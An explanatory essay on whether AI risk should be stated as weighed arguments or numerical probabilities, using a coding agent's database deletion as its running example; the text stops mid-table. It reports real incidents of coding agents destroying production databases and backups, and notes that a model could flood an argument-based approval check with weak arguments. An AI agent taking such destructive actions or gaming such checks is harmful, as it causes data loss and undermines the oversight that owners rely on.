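# Argument strength and numerical probability in judging whether AI is safe

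## The decision, and the two ways of stating its risk

Risk assessment for artificial intelligence means judging how an AI system could cause harm and whether the danger is small enough to accept. Someone must then decide whether to let the system go ahead, and that person needs a description of the danger. An assessor can give it in two main ways. The assessor can set out the reasons for and against thinking the system safe and grade the strength of each, or give a probability, such as a 1% chance of serious loss. Doctors, engineers and intelligence analysts faced the choice between these methods long before AI developers did, and much of the evidence about it comes from their fields.

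### Two decisions

The choice comes up at two points in the life of an AI system. The smaller decision is whether an AI agent may take one action. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages as well as produce text. A coding agent writes and runs software, and may propose dozens or hundreds of commands in a long session.

Users previously approved these commands one at a time. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began making an automated check the default in its coding tool, Claude Code. The check allows some actions and blocks others. Anthropic explained the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were approving 97% of the prompts they saw, many probably by reflex. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused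 it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at risk, so an engineer working with a company's live data might do better. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The larger decision is whether a developer may release a model or use it inside the company, and the answer can differ for each. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public. OpenAI used GPT-4 for roughly six months before launch, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some models are never released. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger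 "Model 2"*, reported that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos, its top line of models, and did not plan to release it.

California's *SB 53* (CalMatters, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they review risk assessments when they decide "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". (A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.) The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

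The two decisions differ in scale and in how much experience there is to draw on. A coding agent runs similar commands repeatedly, and a bad deletion usually shows within hours. A developer doesn't have several hundred comparable releases to count, and hopes never to observe the outcome it is worried about. Frequencies are therefore more useful for estimating the risk of a command than the risk of a release.

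### The basic terms

A hazard is something that could lead to harm, whether or not anyone knows the chance. A script that can delete live records remains a hazard however many times it has run. Drawing on his work with decision software for doctors, Fox (2003) noted in *Probability, logic and the cognitive foundations of rational belief* that a doctor may suspect that a patient is in danger but have little basis for estimating the probability. People often define risk, by contrast, as the severity of a harm multiplied by its probability.

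Fox uses "argument" to mean a reason to believe something or to act. An argument has "the form but not the force of a proof" because it leaves room for other arguments on the opposite side. Argument strength is how well a reason supports or opposes a claim. An assessor can state it very coarsely, recording only whether the reason supports or opposes the claim.

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%, that measures how likely something is. It can be based on counted frequencies or express how strongly a person believes something. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish uncertainty in the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission, from uncertainty about the world, such as whether a piece of evidence is conclusive. An untested backup mostly involves uncertainty about the world, because the stored copy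 is probably already either usable or damaged. A probability that it is usable describes what the assessor knows about the copy.

Calibration is how closely stated chances match actual frequencies. Things given a 10% chance, for example, should happen about one time in ten. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) give the example of a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sun are wrong one time in 20. The forecaster is well calibrated if they give those forecasts a 95% chance of being right, but not if they call them certain. Calibration only shows over many forecasts, so one wet day doesn't prove the 95% wrong.

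A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Barrett and colleagues work with one whose main claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two smaller claims support it: the system would not give attackers extra help with conventional cyberattacks, and it poses no risk of novel ones.

A safety case is an argument, but probabilities can enter it in two places. A developer can include a probability in the claim itself, for example that the chance of damage above a certain sum is no more than 1%. An assessor can also assign a probability to the claim being true, as a measure of confidence in it. Making the claim stronger can lower that confidence. Few people will be very confident of a developer's claim that there is no cyber risk at all, but they may be more confident of a modest one.

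### Argument strength, probability words and the quality of evidence

People discussing risk often fail to distinguish between the strength of an argument, a probability word such as "unlikely", and the quality of the evidence behind either. A medical example, adapted from one of Fox's, shows how they differ.

A doctor wonders whether a 20-year-old patient who has lost weight has a stomach ulcer. The patient has pain after meals, which is a good reason to suspect an ulcer, because ulcers expose pain receptors in the stomach lining to irritation by acid. But ulcers are very rare in people under 50, so the doctor may still call an ulcer "unlikely", even though the argument from pain is fairly strong.

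Now suppose the doctor knows about the pain only from a receptionist's note of a relative's phone call. This evidence is poor, but it gets much better if the doctor asks the patient, who confirms the pain. The link between pain and ulcers is as strong as before, and "unlikely" may still be the right word. Or suppose the patient is 60. The pain is the same and the doctor knows about it equally well, but the main reason for saying "unlikely" no longer applies.

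US intelligence agencies have written this separation into their rules. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has separate standards for describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty and arguing clearly. Analysts who give a likelihood in words must choose from fixed terms with numerical ranges, such as "unlikely" (20% to 45%) and "very unlikely" (5% to 20%). Dhami (2018) notes that without such a list, different people use the same phrase for different degrees of uncertainty.

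Under the same directive, analysts may also give a confidence level, such as "high confidence", for the basis of a judgement, but they must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. The rule addresses a problem described in a research paper from the National Intelligence University, which reports that senior readers' questions showed they were confused when the two appeared together. In intelligence analysis, confidence levels depend mainly on the quality of the sources.

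Safety engineers use "confidence" differently from intelligence analysts. An analyst with "high confidence" that an attack is unlikely has good grounds for giving it a low probability. For Bloomfield and Rushby, confidence in a claim is the assessor's own estimate of the probability that it is true, so an engineer with high confidence in a safety claim thinks it is very probably true. Writers on AI safety cases generally use the word as the engineers do.

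Even "probable" sometimes describes the strength of evidence rather than a chance. According to Fox, the International Agency for Research on Cancer calls a chemical a "possible" carcinogen when scientists have recognised a potential hazard, and a "probable" one when the evidence is better than that. Both terms grade the evidence that a compound can cause cancer, not a person's chance of getting it.

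An experiment that gives some readers the word "unlikely" and others the figure "10%" compares two ways of stating a probability. The result may be useful to people who write risk reports, but it cannot show whether arguments help a decision-maker more than probabilities do, because neither group has seen an argument.

### A request to delete records

Suppose a company must decide whether to approve a coding agent's request to delete duplicate records from its live database. The agent has run similar scripts 300 times without serious loss. The company made a backup last night, but nobody there has ever tested restoring one. The deletion is worth $500 to the company, and an unrecoverable loss would cost it $200,000.

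The numbers are invented, but accidents of this kind do happen. In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of an online course platform. He described the accident in his newsletter, alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, and Fortune (2026) also reported it. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems according to a file recording what exists. He had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and started building duplicates.

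Grigorev told the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from his old computer, and the agent unpacked an older file from it that listed the live systems. The agent then ran a command that destroyed those systems and the database's automatic snapshots. Grigorev had seen the agent's explanation for using that command and thought it logical. He had never fully tested restoring a backup. Staff at Amazon Web Services, his cloud provider, found a snapshot he could not see and restored the data about 24 hours later.

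*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, describes a second case. An agent misinterpreted a routine task, and PocketOS, which makes rental management software, had a 30-hour outage and lost a significant amount of data.

Both cases show that a coding agent can destroy a database and its backups together, so backups may offer less protection than they seem to. Two accidents are not enough to estimate a probability without a count of the times an agent deleted the right records, and nobody publishes reports of those. Severity is easier to state. Anthropic graded past sessions on a harm scale from 0 to 10 and put deleting rows from a live database at 7, but that score does not measure how often such deletions happen.

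An assessor could send the request to a manager as a set of reasons. The 300 earlier runs and last night's backup favour the deletion, but nobody has tried a restore, which counts against relying on that backup. The assessor could instead send one figure for the chance of an unrecoverable loss. From the list of reasons, the manager can see that the backup is untested, but has no obvious way to weigh that against $500 and $200,000. With the figure, the manager can do the sums easily but cannot tell whether the assessor considered the backup. If the assessor sends both, someone still has to weigh the reasons, find a defensible figure and decide how much risk to allow.

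### What would make one form better

Whether reasons or probabilities are better depends on what the decision-maker wants. The most obvious standard is accuracy. ODNI asks analysts for the most accurate judgements their information allows, worded clearly enough that others can check them afterwards. Probabilities are easy to score once enough outcomes are known, but a strong argument for a claim that turns out false is harder to score, because good reasons can support a false claim.

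More accurate judgements may not lead to better decisions. A manager can receive an accurate estimate and misread it, ignore it or weigh it against the wrong consequences. To test decisions, researchers need studies that observe what people do when given a statement of risk, rather than studies that score forecasts.

An outside auditor needs to see how an assessor reached a conclusion and to find any step that looks doubtful. Barrett and colleagues warn that outsiders will struggle to trust a developer's probabilities when they are subjective and nobody else can reproduce them. Written reasons give the auditor something to examine, though a weak step can be hard to find in a long argument.

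The last standard is resistance to abuse, since the people who state a risk often want a particular answer. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two disasters, one involving vague words and the other unjustified figures. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, people took the phrase "fair chance" to mean different things, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers had serious worries about how rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the danger. California's SB 53 covers both words and figures, since it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and a vague word or a subjective figure may be hard to prove false.

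The evidence on these four standards is uneven. Researchers can score thousands of forecasts for accuracy, but they have far fewer ways to measure whether the wording of a safety claim makes it harder to abuse, and discussion of that question relies on cases like Challenger, each with many causes. A good result on one standard doesn't show that a method meets the others, since a method that produces sharper estimates could still be the hardest for an auditor to check.

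## How arguments for and against are weighed without probabilities

The manager deciding on the deletion request had a list of reasons and no obvious way to weigh them. Fox developed a method for doing this while building decision software for doctors. It splits each reason into standard parts, collects the reasons for and against every option, and combines them by a fixed rule. Other researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI, worked out how one argument can defeat another and how to calculate the strengths of arguments in a network.

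### The parts of an argument

Fox's method draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who held in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that formal logic and probability theory have little to do with how people argue in practice. In Toulmin's example, a speaker claims that a man named Harry is a British subject because Harry was born in Bermuda. The claim relies on a general rule, which Toulmin called the warrant, that a man born in Bermuda may be taken to be British. The speaker adds the qualifier "presumably" because both of Harry's parents might have been foreigners, or he might have become an American. If someone challenges the rule, the speaker can cite the Acts of Parliament behind it.

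Fox reduced this to a formula:

Knowledge base + situation ⊢ (Claim : Warrant : Qualifier)

General knowledge and the facts of the case are to the left of the symbol ⊢, which means that the argument on the right follows from them by the permitted rules of inference. An earlier paper, *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning* (Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson, 1993), used the names "sentence", "grounds" and "sign" for much the same three parts. In its example, the claim is that a patient has cancer. The grounds are that she is elderly and has recently lost weight, a classic pattern in advanced disease. The sign indicates that these grounds support the claim.

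The qualifier can be one of four symbols. A plus (+) means the argument supports the claim, and a double plus (++) means it confirms the claim. A minus (−) means the argument opposes the claim, and a double minus (−−) means it rules the claim out. A single plus or minus shows whether the argument is for or against the claim, but not how strong it is. When an argument needs two premises, the conclusion takes the weaker of their qualifiers, so a certain fact combined with a suggestive rule gives only a suggestive argument.

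### From many arguments to one judgement

*A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) describes weighing arguments as one step in a longer sequence. The decision-maker updates their beliefs, sets a goal, lists the options, builds reasons for and against each one, combines the reasons and then commits to an option. The combining step is called aggregation, and it can be done in several ways.

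The simplest method is to count the arguments on each side. One version, which Fox, Cooper and Glasspool call the Bentham rule, subtracts the number of reasons against an option from the number for it. CAPSULE, a program that improved doctors' prescribing in a trial, compares drugs on nine factors, including cost, side effects and interactions with drugs the patient already takes. It then ranks the drugs by the ratio of pros to cons.

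Counting assumes that every argument deserves the same weight. Fox defends this assumption with the principle of insufficient reason, under which someone with no grounds for rating two arguments differently may rate them equally. An assessor often does have such grounds, and can then give the arguments different weights. RAGs, another of Fox's programs, estimates whether a woman has inherited a high risk of breast cancer. Each of its rules has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. One rule applies when two or more parents, siblings or children developed the disease before age 40. The program adds up the weights of the rules that fit the family and assigns the woman to a risk category.

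The third way is to let a conclusive argument override the rest. Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson illustrate this with a tumour cell. Cells normally stop growing at some point, and a tumour cell is a cell, which supports the conclusion that its growth is limited. But tumour cells by definition lack this limit, which confirms the opposite. More arguments about ordinary cells would not change that conclusion.

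Aggregating arguments can also produce a verbal label. Fox describes a scale, which Elvang-Gøransson helped to devise, that defines such labels by the pattern of arguments for and against a claim. A claim is "plausible" if someone can build a consistent argument for it, even if there is also one against. It is "probable" if there is a consistent argument for it and none against. These terms describe the state of the debate rather than the probability that the claim is true, so a claim could be "probable" because nobody has yet looked for an objection.

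### How one argument defeats another

An opponent can attack an argument's conclusion, which Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson call rebutting, or attack something the argument depends on, which they call discounting. If one doctor claims that a patient has an ulcer, another doctor can rebut the claim with evidence that the patient does not have one. The other doctor can instead discount the argument by finding that the pain after meals belongs in another patient's notes. This removes a reason to suspect an ulcer but gives no reason to rule one out. A reason that removes or weakens an argument's support in this way is a defeater, a term that safety engineers also use when they look for weak points in a safety case.

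Parsons, Fox and Coulson, in *Argumentation and risk assessment*, show how one argument can defeat another in StAR, a program that judged whether new chemicals might cause cancer. If a compound contains a group of atoms known to cause cancer in rats, that is an argument that it may cause cancer in humans. The argument fails if the process in rats needs an enzyme that humans don't have, and StAR then lowers its assessment of the risk. The program reported a "probable human carcinogen" for a compound with one warning sign in its structure, evidence that tissue would absorb it, and no counter-argument. When it found arguments on both sides that it could not settle, it called the evidence equivocal.

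A defeater can itself be wrong, so a decision-maker needs a rule for handling chains of attack and reply. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the standard rule in 1995. He ignored the content of the arguments and recorded only which ones attacked which. *Neural-Symbolic Argumentation Mining* explains that the aim is to find sets of arguments that are consistent with each other and together defeat their attackers.

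The most cautious version of the procedure is easy to do by hand. The reviewer accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. Next, the reviewer accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Two arguments that attack only each other stay undecided.

### The deletion request as a set of arguments

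In the deletion example, four arguments bear on the claim that the company will not suffer an unrecoverable loss if the agent runs its script.

| Argument | Grounds | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | The agent has run similar scripts 300 times without serious loss | Supports the claim | Stands |
| Backup | The company made a backup last night and could restore it | Supports the claim | Defeated |
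| Untested restore | Nobody has ever restored one of these backups | Attacks the backup argument | Stands |
| Wrong match | The script could mistake a customer's only record for a duplicate | Opposes the claim | Stands |

Without the third argument, there would be two reasons for the claim and one against. The backup argument assumes that the company could restore the copy, and nobody has evidence for that. No argument counters this objection, so the backup argument fails, leaving one reason on each side. The objection means only that the manager can't rely on the backup yet, and doesn't show that the backup is damaged.

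The analysis also suggests a test, which is to restore the backup to a separate machine and check that the records are there. If they are, the objection no longer holds and the backup argument counts again. If the restore fails, the company learns that it can't rely on the backup, for much less than $200,000. The 300 earlier runs don't show whether the backup works, because none of them required a restore.

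A second objection is that the agent could destroy even a working backup along with the database, as in Grigorev's accident. A successful restore doesn't answer this objection, so someone has to find out where the company keeps the backup and whether the agent's account has permission to delete it.

An assessor using probabilities could find the same two tests, but only after splitting the overall chance of loss into parts, such as the chance of a wrong match and the chance that the backup fails.

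Fox, Cooper and Glasspool also propose that a decision-maker should commit to an option when further information would not change the preference, or when getting it would cost more than a wrong decision. Applied literally, this rule requires too much checking. A wrong approval could cost $200,000, so a manager following the rule would pay for a $10,000 investigation before approving a deletion worth $500, however unlikely the loss. A sensible manager would refuse the request instead. The manager needs some idea of how likely the loss is to decide how much checking it deserves.

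### Fox's case against probability as the only measure

Fox gives three arguments that probability cannot be the only measure of belief, which he calls historical, practical and cognitive. The historical argument starts from a disagreement among scholars, dating from the 17th century, about whether probability describes the world or what a person knows. Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives, settle the dispute by using one number for every kind of uncertainty. Fox finds this elegant but thinks it discards useful distinctions, such as the one between possible and probable. Something is possible if it can happen given what is known about the world, and probable if there is evidence for it. A doctor, for example, has to work out which diseases are possible before ranking them.

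Fox's practical argument is that the probabilities are often unknown. Doctors rarely know how common a disease is among the people they treat, or how often it produces a given symptom. They may not even know which diseases to consider. Fox quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who wrote that "there is essentially only one way to reach a decision sensibly", by combining probabilities with the values of outcomes. Lindley also admitted that he had no scientific advice on how to draw up the list of possible actions, which Fox considers a large part of a doctor's work.

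The cognitive argument is that a person or machine must be able to explain a belief after forming it, and revise it when circumstances change or an assumption turns out to be false. Someone who has kept the reasons for their beliefs can tell which ones to drop when a premise fails, which they could not do from a probability such as 0.8 alone.

These arguments are not equally strong. Insurers use probability successfully even though philosophers disagree about it, and nobody has settled the meaning of argument strength either. A Bayesian can partly answer the practical argument by using a personal estimate when there are no statistics, but that does not help with listing the options. The cognitive argument shows that people should keep their reasons, but they can still state a probability as well.

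Most of this doesn't undermine Fox's conclusion, because he objects only to using probability for everything. He allows a qualifier to be a probability, and treats Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, as one way of aggregating arguments. He and Simon Parsons have also argued that, under certain technical conditions, a procedure based on arguments gives the same answers as a Bayesian one.

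Fox names John Maynard Keynes as a forerunner. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes wrote that probability in its most basic sense is "the logical relation between two sets of propositions", meaning how far the evidence supports a conclusion. He thought that this relation often has no numerical value and that some pairs of probabilities cannot even be ranked. He also separated the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the argument, roughly how much relevant evidence it takes into account. New evidence always adds weight, but it can raise or lower the probability.

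### Inferences that statistics do not cover

Examining arguments is most clearly useful when a conclusion needs many steps and only some are supported by statistics. *Truth or Consequences* (McBurney and Parsons, 1999) analyzes a common kind of scientific claim, that a chemical causes cancer in humans at a certain dose. The evidence usually comes from an experiment in which researchers give two or three doses to groups of animals and none to a control group, then count the cancers.

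McBurney and Parsons say that at least ten kinds of inference separate this experiment from the claim about humans, and they list twelve. Only one is statistical, the inference from the animals in the experiment to the wider population of that species. Others go from closely related laboratory animals to a more varied population, from animals to humans, from large doses to small ones, from a pure chemical to the mixtures people meet in daily life, and from the human population to a particular person.

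Some of these steps are very uncertain. Formaldehyde caused nasal cancers in rats but not in mice, and studies of workers exposed to it found no significant increase in such cancers. Researchers give animals high doses because testing low ones would require enormous numbers of animals, so they need a model to estimate the effect of a low dose. For aflatoxin, a mould poison found in peanuts, two models with good theoretical support gave estimates of human risk that differed by a factor of 40,000. A statistician could calculate a precise margin of error for the result in rats, but it would not account for any of the difference between the models.

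Numbers may still be useful for the other steps. McBurney and Parsons say that society would be better off with a limit on the possible error in each step, as it has for statistical inference, and that it might be possible to combine these limits. They worked from outside the field and expected some scientists to find their list pedantic. Still, the list shows that the margin of error for one step should not be treated as the uncertainty of the whole conclusion. A developer who infers from laboratory tests that an AI model is safe to release must defend a similar series of steps, from the test questions to real users and from the model alone to the model with tools.

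The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen based a measure of support on eliminating doubts like these. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), he proposed that investigators list the factors that could make a claim fail, starting with the most important, and test the claim against more and more of them. The claim's support depends on how far down the list it survives. If it passes the first three of seven tests, its grade is three out of seven. This grade is a rank, so it cannot be multiplied like a probability. If two claims each have grade three, the claim that both are true also has grade three, whereas two independent claims with a 60% chance each have only a 36% chance of both being true. A claim with grade zero has no support yet, but it may still be true.

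The drug thalidomide shows why the difference matters. McBurney and Parsons note that the animal and human trials before its release included no pregnant subjects and revealed no adverse effects. Testing thousands more people who were not pregnant would have produced better statistics without resolving the doubt about the drug's safety in pregnancy. Similarly, in the deletion request, another 300 clean runs would improve the estimate of how often the script misbehaves but add little on Cohen's measure, whereas one test restore would eliminate a doubt that is still open. However, the measure depends on how complete the list of doubts is, because a doubt that nobody has thought of doesn't lower the grade.

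### Numbers that are not probabilities

Plus and minus signs are too coarse for some purposes, so many researchers now give arguments numerical strengths. They draw a graph in which each point is an argument and each arrow shows that one argument supports or attacks another. Every argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which a formula then adjusts. As *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) explains, the usual formulas first combine an argument's supporters and attackers, then use the result to raise or lower its base score.

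The deletion request makes a small example. Let the claim that there will be no unrecoverable loss start at 0.5. Give the track record a score of 0.6, the backup 0.8, the untested restore 0.75 and the wrong match 0.5. All five numbers are invented. A widely used formula, DF-QuAD, gives these results:

- The backup, after the attack on it: 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2
- The two supporting arguments combined: 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.68
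- Support minus attack: 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18
- The claim: 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.18 = 0.59

If nobody had raised the untested restore, the claim would have reached 0.71.

The 0.59 depends on the choice of formula and on base scores that nobody obtained by counting outcomes, so it is not a 59% chance of avoiding a loss. Quadratic Energy, another common formula, adds strengths together, which DF-QuAD does not. With the same five numbers, it gives the backup argument a strength of 0.51 instead of 0.2, and the claim a strength of 0.64. Neither answer is wrong, because the two formulas rest on different assumptions about how much an attack should weaken an argument.

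Developers of practical systems sometimes say that the weights they give to evidence are not probabilities. *A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support in Multimodal Assessment* describes a tool for assessing children whose sight problems may come from the brain. Experts chose the tool's weights, and the paper says they were not "learned from outcomes, calibrated as probabilities", or agreed through a formal process.

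Other graphs do carry real probabilities. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) describes a version in which each argument and each attack has a probability of being present. A computer works through the possible graphs, or a random sample if there are too many, and calculates how likely a claim is to survive. The paper is about which further information an intelligence analyst should seek. In the example of the untested backup, a plain list of attacks was enough to answer that question.

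These graphs have a new use now that language models can write the arguments. *MArgE* (2025) describes a method that Freedman and colleagues published the same year. A model writes and scores arguments for and against a factual claim, a formula such as DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength, and the system labels the claim true if that strength is at least 0.5. *MArgE* itself merges arguments from several models. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses rewards based on the formula to train the model that writes the arguments, and adds "uncertain" as a third verdict. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) uses graphs to assess how well models summarise debates.

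The method is appealing because a person can inspect the graph, remove a bad argument and see the verdict change. The arithmetic can be checked, but the base scores may still be a language model's guesses. A cut-off of 0.5 also suits true-or-false questions better than deciding whether to allow an action. Such a system would count the claim about the deletion, which scores 0.59, as true, although the company has never tested its backup.

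### Where the method breaks

Overlapping evidence is a serious problem for any method that adds up arguments. In their cancer example, Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson give two arguments arbitrary strengths of 0.7 and 0.5 and combine them as 0.7 + 0.5 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.85. They state that this treats the symptoms as independent. If both arguments rested on the same fact, the second would add nothing and the combined strength should stay at 0.7.

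An assessor can easily count the same evidence twice without noticing. One engineer may say that the agent's scripts have caused no serious loss, and another that the operations team has never had to repair its work, when both may be describing the same 300 runs. Dung's rule doesn't prevent this, since neither argument attacks the other. People who multiply probabilities can double-count too, but probability theory has a standard way to express the overlap, which is the probability of the second fact given the first. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) cites formulas that some argument researchers have developed to allow for similarity between arguments, but an assessor still has to recognise that two arguments are similar.

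Several weak reasons can also outweigh a strong one. With simple counting, two trivial points in favour beat one serious objection. Numerical strengths reduce this problem but don't remove it. In DF-QuAD, ten supporting arguments of strength 0.1 each combine to 0.65, which outweighs an objection of 0.6. An assessor can protect a decisive objection by marking it as conclusive, but only if they recognise its importance beforehand.

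Whether this is a fault depends on the use. Potyka and Booth, in *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, call a formula open-minded if enough opposing arguments can eventually overturn any starting belief, which they consider desirable in many applications. Open-mindedness makes sense for product reviews, where each new argument may come from another customer. It is riskier when the party seeking permission also supplies the arguments, since a language model can write fifty weak ones in seconds. The tool for assessing children's sight has two features that would help here. It keeps only a limited number of the strongest lines of evidence, and it requires one condition to hold before any weights count.

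Weighing arguments without probabilities also makes rare but severe harms hard to judge. "The script could delete the wrong records" gets a minus sign whether the chance is one in 50 or one in 50,000, and whether the loss would be $2,000 or $200,000. The assessor could give the argument more weight for a larger loss, but the weight would then mix the size of the harm with the strength of the reason for expecting it. Assessors can use argument strength to identify a hazard and show which safeguards have failed, but it gives them no scale for comparing a small chance of disaster with a modest, likely gain.

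Finally, the method produces no score that could identify a bad assessor. A long record of forecasts can show that someone's probabilities are badly calibrated, but an assessor who called an argument strong can reply, after an accident, that it was strong and the company was unlucky. Reviewers can look for false premises and missed objections, but they can't measure how reliable the grading is from a single case. They could count how often claims with "strong" support turned out to be false across many cases. That would work only if assessors used the grades consistently, and each grade would then correspond to a frequency, much like the probability words that intelligence analysts use.

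## How a probability is estimated, and how its accuracy is checked

The manager in the deletion example could not tell from a list of reasons whether the danger was one in 50 or one in 50,000. An assessor who works with probabilities has to supply that number. Assessors usually start from how often similar things have gone wrong, adjust for what is different this time, and compare the result with other people's estimates. Once enough outcomes are known, anyone can score the estimates against them.

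### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that an assessor treats as similar to the present one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives car insurance as an easy case. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of drivers in the same city, and can narrow the class by age or type of car. Choosing a class is harder in politics. The paper quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who noted that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Each class could give a different starting figure.

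For the deletion request, the obvious class is the agent's 300 earlier scripts. None caused serious loss, but the next one could. For someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, a standard formula puts the chance of another success, after n successes in n trials, at (n + 1)/(n + 2). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies this formula to methods of writing software that have always worked so far. For the 300 scripts, the formula gives a 301/302 chance of success, which leaves a 0.33% chance of serious loss.

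This figure does not account for the backup. An assessor who assumes that the untested backup would fail can use 0.33% as the chance of an unrecoverable loss. One who thinks the backup has a 50% chance of working would halve that figure.

Littlewood and Strigini also warn that the new case may not belong to the class at all. If most of the 300 scripts only added records, their results are weak evidence about a script that deletes records, and a margin of error calculated from the 300 runs doesn't account for that difference.

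### Updating with Bayes' rule

The assessor then adjusts the starting figure for evidence about this particular script. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. It is simplest in odds, where 0.33% becomes 1 to 301:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose an engineer first runs the script on a copy of the data, and this trial exposes 90% of harmful scripts but also raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones.

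- If the trial raises an alarm, the ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. The odds of harm become 18 to 301, a probability of 5.6%.
- If it raises no alarm, the ratio is 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. The odds become about 1 to 2,860, a probability of 0.035%.

Even after an alarm, the script is probably harmless because harmful scripts are so rare, just as an ulcer was still unlikely in the 20-year-old with pain after meals. The likelihood ratio is the closest concept in probability theory to argument strength, since it measures how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, whatever the starting point. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the logarithm of this ratio, a measure they credit to Good, to check how well the evidence in a safety case separates a true claim from a false one.

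An assessor can multiply several ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. Otherwise the assessor counts the same fact twice, as can also happen with arguments. The ratios also need a source. The 90% and 5% above are invented, and in a real company they might be one engineer's guess.

### Combining several assessors

Suppose three assessors put the chance of serious loss at 0.1%, 0.3% and 3%. Their average is 1.1%, almost entirely because of the highest estimate. The median is 0.3%. The geometric mean of odds is 0.45%, calculated by converting the estimates to odds, multiplying them, taking the cube root and converting the result back to a probability. The choice of method therefore changes the answer almost fourfold in this example. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*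 (2026), Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, uses the geometric mean of odds after trimming the extreme answers.

Assessors can also exchange views before anyone combines their figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a senior colleague.

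Combining forecasts improves accuracy on questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a large gain. But individual errors cancel out only if they differ. If three assessors have all read the same overly optimistic memo, taking their median will not remove the error they got from it.

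### The coherence argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that degrees of belief ought to obey the rules of probability. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 70% chance that the backup works and a 50% chance that it doesn't. If she treats these as fair prices, she will pay $70 for a ticket worth $100 if the backup works, and $50 for one worth $100 if it fails. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $120, collects $100 and loses $20 whatever happens. If her two figures added up to less than 100%, someone could buy both tickets from her, and she would again be certain to lose. No such set of bets can guarantee a loss for a person whose probabilities follow the rules.

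The argument does not show that consistent numbers are accurate. An engineer who gives 99% and 1% avoids the trap, and so does one who gives 1% and 99%, though one of them is badly wrong about the backup. The argument also assumes that a person has a price for every bet, but Keynes, who thought that many probabilities have no numerical value, could decline to trade. It therefore gives people good reason to make any probabilities they state consistent, but does not oblige them to turn their reasons into numbers.

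### Scoring forecasts

Accuracy needs a comparison with outcomes. The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability stated in each, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the invented example below, three assessors estimate the chance of damage for each of ten scripts, two of which do damage.

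| Assessor | Six scripts, no damage | Two scripts, no damage | Two scripts, damage | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.10 |
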